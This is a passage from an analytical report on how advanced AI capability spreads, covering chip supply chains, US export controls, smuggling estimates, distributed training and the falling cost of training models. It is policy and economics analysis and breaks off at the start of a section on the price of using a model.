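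Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Moonshot can sue a large company that breaks K3's licence, and it can keep its next model closed, but it cannot take back the copies of K3 that people have downloaded. If testers discover a dangerous ability a year after release, everyone who downloaded the model already has access to it.

### What each protection costs the developer

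A developer can choose not to release its model's weights, but it then loses customers who want their own copy and outside companies that would have improved or hosted the model. This loss is small for Anthropic or OpenAI, which have enough chips and customers to sell access directly, but it would be serious for Moonshot. A company that withholds its weights also cannot stop a competitor from publishing an equally good model.

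Protection against theft becomes much more demanding at the top of RAND's scale. A company can keep out most criminals with careful management and a larger security team, but keeping out a determined state would probably mean giving up much of the convenience of a modern data centre. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design with very limited outside connections, software that operators cannot freely change, and strict limits on physical access. It recommends the design for national security, emergency services and trial projects, because its restrictions make it unsuitable for general use. A company with millions of online customers, whose researchers change the software constantly, could protect a few especially dangerous models this way but not its main business.

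Distillation is the hardest to prevent, because the company sells the answers that a competitor wants to copy. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns across many accounts, shares warning signs with other companies, and has tightened its checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts. These checks also burden honest students, researchers and founders. The American agencies suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

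The most effective defence is to offer the best model only to selected customers, or to nobody outside the company. Competitors would then have to distil from older models. But the developer would lose most of the income from its best product, and it needs that money to train the next one.

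## Does access to chips still limit who can build advanced AI?

Anyone who steals, copies or downloads a model still needs chips to run it, and building a better one takes tens of thousands of them. Chips are the closest thing in AI to fissile material, because they are essential, very few companies can make them, and a government can count them, stop them at a border and look for the buildings that hold them.

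### Who makes the chips

An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die, a piece of silicon at most about three centimetres across, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the model's weights and deliver them fast enough to keep the die working. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but doesn't manufacture them. Taiwan's TSMC makes the logic dies for Nvidia and nearly all its rivals, and almost all HBM comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron.

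TSMC depends in turn on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest patterns. ASML does not ship these machines to China, although Chinese buyers can still get some older types, as Heffernan notes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use the older machines. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC also wastes more silicon. Heffernan cites a CNAS estimate that only 26% of the dies from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

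Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, because a government only has to watch a few factories. A simpler way of making chips would change this, but new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

Most finished chips also end up with a few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) found that the record capacity of a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

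### Why chips are harder to control than plutonium

Companies all over the world want AI chips for ordinary business, while hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry wants to buy plutonium. By December 2025, Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips at about $27,000 each, or over $50 billion in total, according to a Reuters report cited in Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock. As with fast computers, a market this large gives companies a reason to campaign against controls.

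A chip that has trained one model can train the next and then run models for customers for years, unlike the plutonium in a bomb, which can be used only once. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, finds that developers have used each generation of chips to train frontier models for about four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which first shipped in 2022. If a government blocks chip sales to a rival today, the rival can therefore keep using the chips it has already bought.

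Unlike plutonium, chips keep improving. This helps a government that wants to keep a rival away from the frontier, because the rival's old chips make up a smaller share of the world's compute every year. It doesn't help stop a particular capability from spreading, because old chips can still do everything they could when new, and better software lets them do more.

### American controls since October 2022

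In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that complied with the rules by exchanging data with one another more slowly. In October 2023 the department closed this gap with an update that broadened the rules (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

The broader rule relied on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

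*TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation*

Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying that by 8 bits gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 16,000. The main limit for exports to China was 4,800, with a lower limit for chips that had high performance for their area. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. It did about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic but could read from its memory faster. A chip running a language model spends much of its time reading weights from memory, so the H20 was far better for inference than you would expect from its TPP.

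In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to US export controls and extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment made abroad. A month later, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped chip sales to many of them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

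In April 2025 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which had already bought almost $18 billion worth. The department lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government then blocked imports of the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% payment to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials used to presume they would refuse such licences, but now judge each application separately. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000, and the rule now also takes account of memory bandwidth, the H20's strong point, which must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments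 to American customers, and exports must not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Trump also imposed a 25% tariff on imports of these chips when they are not for American use, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The tariff is apparently how the government collects its payment, since chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing.

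When the United States raised its export limits on computers in the 1990s, ordinary machines had already passed the old limits. The government chose to allow sales of the H200 before ordinary chips had caught up in the same way, when it could still have kept the H200 out of legal trade.

For months, the change had no effect. On 24 February a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The chips had still not shipped in late April because the two governments disagreed about the terms (The Standard, *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*, 2026). In May Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market.

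### Renting chips abroad

For most of this period, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in another country's data centre that it could not legally import, because the rules mainly covered where a chip went and not who used it over the internet. Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies get this way, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts an upper bound on it. Of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, about 9 million are available to rent, and customers from the rest of the world surely rent most of these. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, according to its specifications.) ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't find out how China uses foreign compute unless it requires data centre owners to identify their customers.

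On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a new rule on exports of advanced chips. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply these chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in China or certain other countries. If the data centre's operator will not disclose enough about its customers, the exporter must assume it needs a licence. Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

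Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is far too few to train a frontier model but enough to hold dozens of copies of Kimi K3, so the rule mainly restricts training and very large services. A company could try to evade the limit, which counts linked data centres together, by spreading its work across unconnected ones or hiding behind a foreign subsidiary. The Legal 500 points out that the department has not explained how it will judge applications, so the rule could turn out to be strict or lenient.

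### Smuggling

The same rule requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials believe many chips reach China through these countries. The Malaysian trade figures that Epoch AI examined are one sign of this.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

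Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers on China's grey market by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise openly and reporters can talk to them.

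Two cases make up most of the known total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that redirected them to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. Both cases were still allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

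The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that the authorities and the press detect about a quarter of all smuggling, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The two organizations' estimates are broadly consistent, but Epoch AI borrowed some of its assumptions from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

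If the central estimate is right, smugglers supplied about as much compute as xAI had at the time. That is enough for a leading AI developer, but it was only about 3% of the world total, and many Chinese companies had to share it. Smuggling also grows when legal sales stop. The Financial Times found that dealers in China sold over $1 billion of banned chips in the three months when the H20 was restricted.

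### Can China make its own?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates to compare Huawei's output with other quantities of compute.

| Compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's largest known AI site, at Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 |
| H20 chips that China bought before April 2025 | 220,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 |
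| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| OpenAI's data centres | 1.7 million |
| Nvidia's expected output in 2026 | 23 million |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but each one is several times weaker, so their total computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

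Even this output depends on foreign parts. The previous model, the Ascend 910C, contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says Chinese factories also use tens of billions of dollars' worth of American, Dutch and Japanese equipment. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. After that, the main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the Chinese manufacturer CXMT has only begun to make in quantity. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produces that year, its output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

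In the next few years, American chip exports would probably add much more to China's compute than they would take away from Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia has long argued that export controls help its foreign competitors by handing them the Chinese market, and the argument has some merit. Orders for Huawei's Ascend 950 surged in April 2026 after DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to the chip, and Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least on paper. But Huawei is short of memory and good factories, and extra customers cannot quickly fix either problem. Even without American controls, Beijing would have encouraged Chinese buyers to use domestic chips, since it blocked the H20 itself and has told new data centres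 with state funding to buy only Chinese chips.

China has plenty of electricity for AI data centres, but its supply of good chips is limited. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in the country, yet in November 2026 Epoch AI concluded that it had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much heat it could remove, and from this estimated the site's electricity use and number of chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives the estimate as about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028 (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026), but the largest American sites will also have grown by then.

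Comparing single sites can exaggerate the American lead, because China may spread its chips over more sites. But the national figures for chip production and ownership also show a very large lead.

Chinese chips are already good enough for much everyday use. On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for large numbers of customers on the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's chip with faster memory. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*, DeepSeek's own data show that each chip earns about 37% as much per hour as an unnamed rival chip. DeepSeek did not publish what it pays for the chips or their electricity, so these data do not establish which chip is cheaper to use.

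TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. On paper, they would equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly the present capacity of Horinger. They would take up about half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the plan depends heavily on Huawei's factories.

DeepSeek intends to use the new chips only for inference. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. They can train on Chinese chips instead, though at a higher cost. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's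 AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If Meituan is right, Chinese hardware can already produce large models, and the shortage mainly limits how many China can train and how large they can be.

### What happens once someone has trained the model?

Export controls work best against training, which needs thousands of chips in one place. To contain a finished model whose weights are public, a government would also have to control every cluster large enough to run it. A single server with eight chips could be enough to run a model like Kimi K3. Barnett thinks containing a public model is so much harder than restricting training that governments should try to prevent a catastrophically dangerous model from being trained at all.

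Chips still limit how much someone can do with a finished model. Eight chips can serve a small group of people, but not a country's companies or its army. Many models also do better with more computing time per problem. Barnett notes that if a dangerous task required a very large amount of computing time, only the owners of big clusters could attempt it, and governments might already be watching them. Monitoring big clusters would not catch a task that a few copies of the model could do in a week.

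### Joining small clusters together

Controls on training would also weaken if developers no longer needed to put all their chips in one place. Normally, each group of chips in a training run works on different data, and the groups share their proposed adjustments to the weights before the next step. This is quick inside a data centre but would be far too slow over the internet. A model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes each, comes to 144 gigabytes. Sending that once over an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit per second would take about 19 minutes, and a training run can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

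In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method for training one model across separate clusters of chips. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The clusters then combine the changes to their copies and continue from the result. They communicate hundreds of times less often than in standard training, and the finished model can be almost as good. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread over three continents.

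The developers of Covenant-72B, which came out in March 2026, described it as the largest training run of this kind up to then. It has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the total was about

*6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP*

That is about a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP, a level GPT-4 had passed three years earlier. Distributed training works, but the public examples still use far less compute than frontier training runs.

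Connecting chips over longer distances also does not reduce the number a developer needs, so it does little for a country with too few. The method would be most useful to someone who has many chips in small groups and wants to avoid attention, or who faces a rule that applies only to large clusters.

Barnett suggests that a government could limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, since methods like DiLoCo usually require each cluster to hold a full copy of the model. It could also lower the permitted size of these clusters, or ask internet providers to look for the regular bursts of data that such training produces. Lower limits would bring many more ordinary businesses and universities under supervision, and a skilled developer might disguise the traffic.

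### Would limits on compute slow research?

Even if chip controls kept someone from training a large model today, better methods could later let them build an equally capable one with the chips they have. Whether controls can prevent this depends on how much compute it takes to discover those methods.

On this question, Scher cites Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which covers 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and each model was trained on a single machine with eight chips.

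Some innovations need a lot of hardware but hardly any calculation. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training data and memory among many chips, took a negligible number of operations to test, but the researchers needed a cluster about as fast as 50 H100s. A quarter of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Many of these change how the chips do a calculation but not its result, so researchers can check that they work without training a whole model.

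Even if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, they could have developed about half of the innovations. They could also have developed about half under a limit on total operations equal to the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in China, which already has enough hardware for this research.

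The study probably understates how much compute the research took. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and many don't include the expensive tests that show whether an idea still works in a large model. Barnett also had no access to the methods of closed models and left out reinforcement learning. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so some of the innovations above the limit might still have been possible within it.

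A more basic problem is that the study counts every innovation equally. If the half that needed more compute contributed most of the progress, a limit on compute would have slowed progress far more than the count suggests. Barnett leaves that question to future work. The conclusion about China is therefore convincing for coming up with new ideas, but less convincing for finding out which of them work at the frontier, where American companies can run many more large experiments.

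Research also needs more computing power each year. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of calculation, the FLOP used rose about 2.5-fold each year, and the speed of the hardware rose about twofold. If this continues, by 2028 half of new innovations will need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s or more. A limit at that level, 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025, could slow research noticeably. But it would affect hundreds of universities and companies that have never tried to build a frontier model, and someone would have to check that they all complied.

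## Does the cost of AI still keep most actors out?

Compute is the largest expense in building advanced AI, and the companies at the frontier spend far more on it every year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Meanwhile, the cost of training a model as good as those of 2023 fell steeply. Cost therefore keeps almost everyone from building a frontier model, but it may only delay them from building one that matches older models. The length of that delay depends mainly on how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Researchers call this fall software progress and have found it very hard to measure.

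### What the frontier costs

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. According to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

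Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. It can sign such contracts because it has customers. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and its operating loss was only $567 million. A newcomer would have to raise the same sums from investors or a government before earning anything. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

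Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) estimates that the infrastructure the largest laboratories are planning will cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their profits. Based on Anthropic's case, Epoch AI judges that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing that stops them.

The cost of a single training run has risen more slowly than these totals. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to track the highest cost of any run to date. That figure roughly doubled each year, from less than $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026, when it was about ten times the cost of GPT-4's run in 2023.

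These estimates include only the share of the chips' purchase price attributed to the run. A developer that buys its own chips must pay the full price upfront, so it needs much more capital than one run costs.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A simple formula describes how the cost of reaching a set level of ability changes over time:

*C(t) = C₀ / (s × h)^t*

*C₀* is what it costs to reach that level today, and *C(t)* is what it will cost in *t* years. Software progress, *s*, is the factor by which the necessary compute falls each year, and *h* is the factor by which the compute a dollar buys grows each year.

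Suppose a training run costs $100 million today and chips get no cheaper, so that *h* = 1. If *s* = 3, the same capability costs $100 million ÷ 27 after three years, or about $3.7 million, which many companies could afford. If *s* = 10, it costs $100 million ÷ 1,000, or $100,000, which a small criminal group could afford.

Cheaper hardware makes the cost fall faster. With *h* = 1.3, which is about Epoch AI's figure for recent years, and *s* = 3, the run costs $1.7 million after three years. A chip shortage could slow this fall for a while by raising the price of compute.

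GPT-2 is a real example from the bottom of the scale. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimates that the company paid about $43,000 to train it in 2019. Seven years later, his free program nanochat took three hours and $73 on eight H100 chips to train a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost had fallen about 600-fold, so *s* × *h* was about 2.5.

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests that this fall might break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better use of the chips and 8-fold from better data. Byrnes did not test these numbers, but they show how costs could fall very far without a revolution in algorithms.

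### Why estimates of software progress differ

To estimate *s*, researchers need to know how much compute each model took to train, how capable it is and when it came out. Leading companies keep their training compute secret. Capability is also hard to track for long, because models eventually score close to 100% on any popular test, which can then no longer measure further progress.

The simplest method is to choose a level of ability, plot the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how steeply the line falls. Each line is usually based on a handful of models, so the results are erratic. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who has worked on several of these estimates, mentions one line that implied a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) described the method as quite unreliable but used it as a check on its main estimate. It found yearly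 reductions in compute of between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median of around 10-fold.

Researchers can also fit an equation that relates compute, ability and time across many models at once. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 for language models released between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given performance had fallen about threefold each year. Most older discussions use that figure. But Ho and colleagues assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that, with this corrected, the estimated growth in efficiency could be as much as nine times slower.

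The threefold estimate also covers only pretraining, but much of the recent improvement in AI has come from later stages, such as the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes these later gains. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that wants an international halt to superintelligence development.) The study drew lines for a range of ability levels, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median line fell 16-fold a year, while a weighted average, using weights the author chose by judgement, fell about 60-fold. The median is safer because a few very steep lines can dominate an average. Overall, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

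MIRI measured how cheaply anyone could reproduce an ability after another developer had reached it. Progress of this kind matters for proliferation, and it may be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can learn from the leaders. But MIRI's estimate of its pace is probably somewhat too high, because developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular tests, and reasoning models need less training partly because they do more computation each time someone uses them.

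Ho's best guess, which also covers the later stages of training, is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The table applies these estimates to a training run that costs $100 million today, assuming that chip prices stay the same.

| Software progress per year | Source of the figure | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Ho's range | $12.5 million |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | $3.7 million |
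| 10× | Ho's best guess | $100,000 |
| 16× | MIRI's median | $24,000 |
| 50× | High end of Ho's range | $800 |
| 60× | MIRI's weighted average | $460 |

The last two rows are not believable as forecasts. GPT-4 cost about $78 million to train. If *s* had been 60 since its release in March 2023, someone could have matched it three years later for about $360, and nothing like that has happened. A very high rate might hold for a particular ability for a year or so, but it cannot be the normal rate for several years.

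All of these estimates predate a recent jump in progress at OpenAI. In November 2026 the company published figures on how well 13 of its models predict text from its own code after pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The figures alone do not show how much of this came from better software rather than more compute. If software accounts for much of it, *s* is now higher inside OpenAI than the older estimates suggest, but an actor with little money gains nothing until the methods spread beyond the company.

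### Better data

Ho is uneasy about even the tenfold estimate. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold gain each year would make it about a million times more efficient. Its design has many refinements, but it is not different enough from GPT-2's to explain a gain that large.

The researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the improvement comes from training data. Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages, but now they filter the web heavily, pay experts to write new material and have AI models generate more. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, also helps. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute.

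Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the argument by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, while replacing the recipe was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. With both changes, efficiency grew only 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would still cost about $26 million three years later.

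Patel and Han give several reasons why their result is lower than other estimates. None of their models used more than 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of GPT-4's training compute, and some newer methods only help much larger models. They also left out AI-generated data and reinforcement learning. On the other hand, they suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good.

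A developer with little money can get some of these improvements for free. The collections in the experiment are free to download, and so is the educational text that nanochat uses. But the leading companies do not share the material they buy from experts or the reinforcement-learning environments they build. To produce good artificial data, a developer also needs access to a good model, which somebody else has usually paid to train.

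### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, offer another explanation for the high estimates. Ho and colleagues had calculated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations of that period from a small model, one or several at a time, they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding innovations they knew only from other research still left the total below 100-fold.

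They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, at different sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. This advantage grew with the size of the training run, and extrapolating the trend suggests that the transformer needed a few hundred times less compute at the scale typical of 2023. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting this also saved more compute in larger runs. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

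This is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights and frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Ho points out that the pattern might change in between. But the small-scale measurements are direct evidence that an innovation can help a rich developer much more than a poor one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that small developers have seen gains closer to those from better hardware.

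A developer can switch from LSTMs to transformers only once. Anyone who spends $100 million on a training run today already uses a transformer and balances the size of the model against the amount of text. *C₀* therefore includes both gains, and a value of *s* that comes mostly from them would overstate how much further the cost can fall.

That explanation fits MIRI's lines less well, because the models behind them are recent and nearly all of them already had both improvements, yet the compute needed for a given score still fell quickly. The most likely reasons are better data, distillation and the later stages of training. So costs fall quickly for an actor with little money mainly because richer developers keep producing things it can use, such as published methods, filtered text and the answers of stronger models. If those developers shared less, the cost of catching up would fall more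 slowly.

### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million model

*C₀* is the cost of one successful run. A developer also pays for experiments, failed runs, data, staff, and models it never releases. People often confuse the cost of one run with the developer's total spending, and the best-known case is DeepSeek-V3.

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training V3 had taken 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that came to $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated in the report that this figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. When the company released R1, which it had built on V3, in January 2025, many people mistook the figure for the full price of competing with OpenAI. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January.

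The number is credible for what it covers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run from

*cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about

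*6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP*

Denain and Wu generally assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With the peak speed they give for the low-precision arithmetic that V3 used, the formula gives a cost of about $2.6 million to $12 million. DeepSeek's figure is well inside that range.

That figure is far below the full cost of developing the model. Two Chinese companies disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026, so Denain and Wu could compare it with OpenAI's.

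| Company and period | Spending on compute for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If V3's final run accounted for a similar share, the compute for the whole project cost between $25 million and $60 million, not including staff. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The share may have been smaller at DeepSeek, which pays lower salaries, but a realistic total is still several times the famous figure, and perhaps more than ten times.

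Some critics, in turn, overstated the cost of V3. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, which is a reasonable measure of what a newcomer might have to invest to work as DeepSeek does. But DeepSeek shared the servers with its parent company, a hedge fund, and could use them for many models, so that figure is not the cost of V3.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued at the time that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly what the trend predicted. He put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a somewhat stronger model from mid-2024, at a few tens of millions of dollars, and guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $30 million to train could be matched for $7.5 million a year later. Amodei was defending export controls and his own company's spending, but the arithmetic is sound. DeepSeek's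 engineering was very good, but other capable developers could probably have trained a similar model for a similar price at about the same time.

### How much does a follower save?

A company that learns from others what works can skip many experiments, so it should spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs than the leader does. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models, whose training costs are very uncertain. Without Hailuo, the share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive.

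MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than 5% of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development, and both released models that people use for serious work. Part of the saving must come from following others, though OpenAI also had a wider range of projects and more ambitious goals.

Even so, a follower of this kind spends well over $100 million a year on compute, without counting salaries. Criminal groups, universities and most companies can't afford that, but a medium-sized country could pay it from an ordinary science or defence budget. A government that fails to build a competitive model at this level is more likely to lack chips or experienced researchers than money.

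### The falling price of using a model

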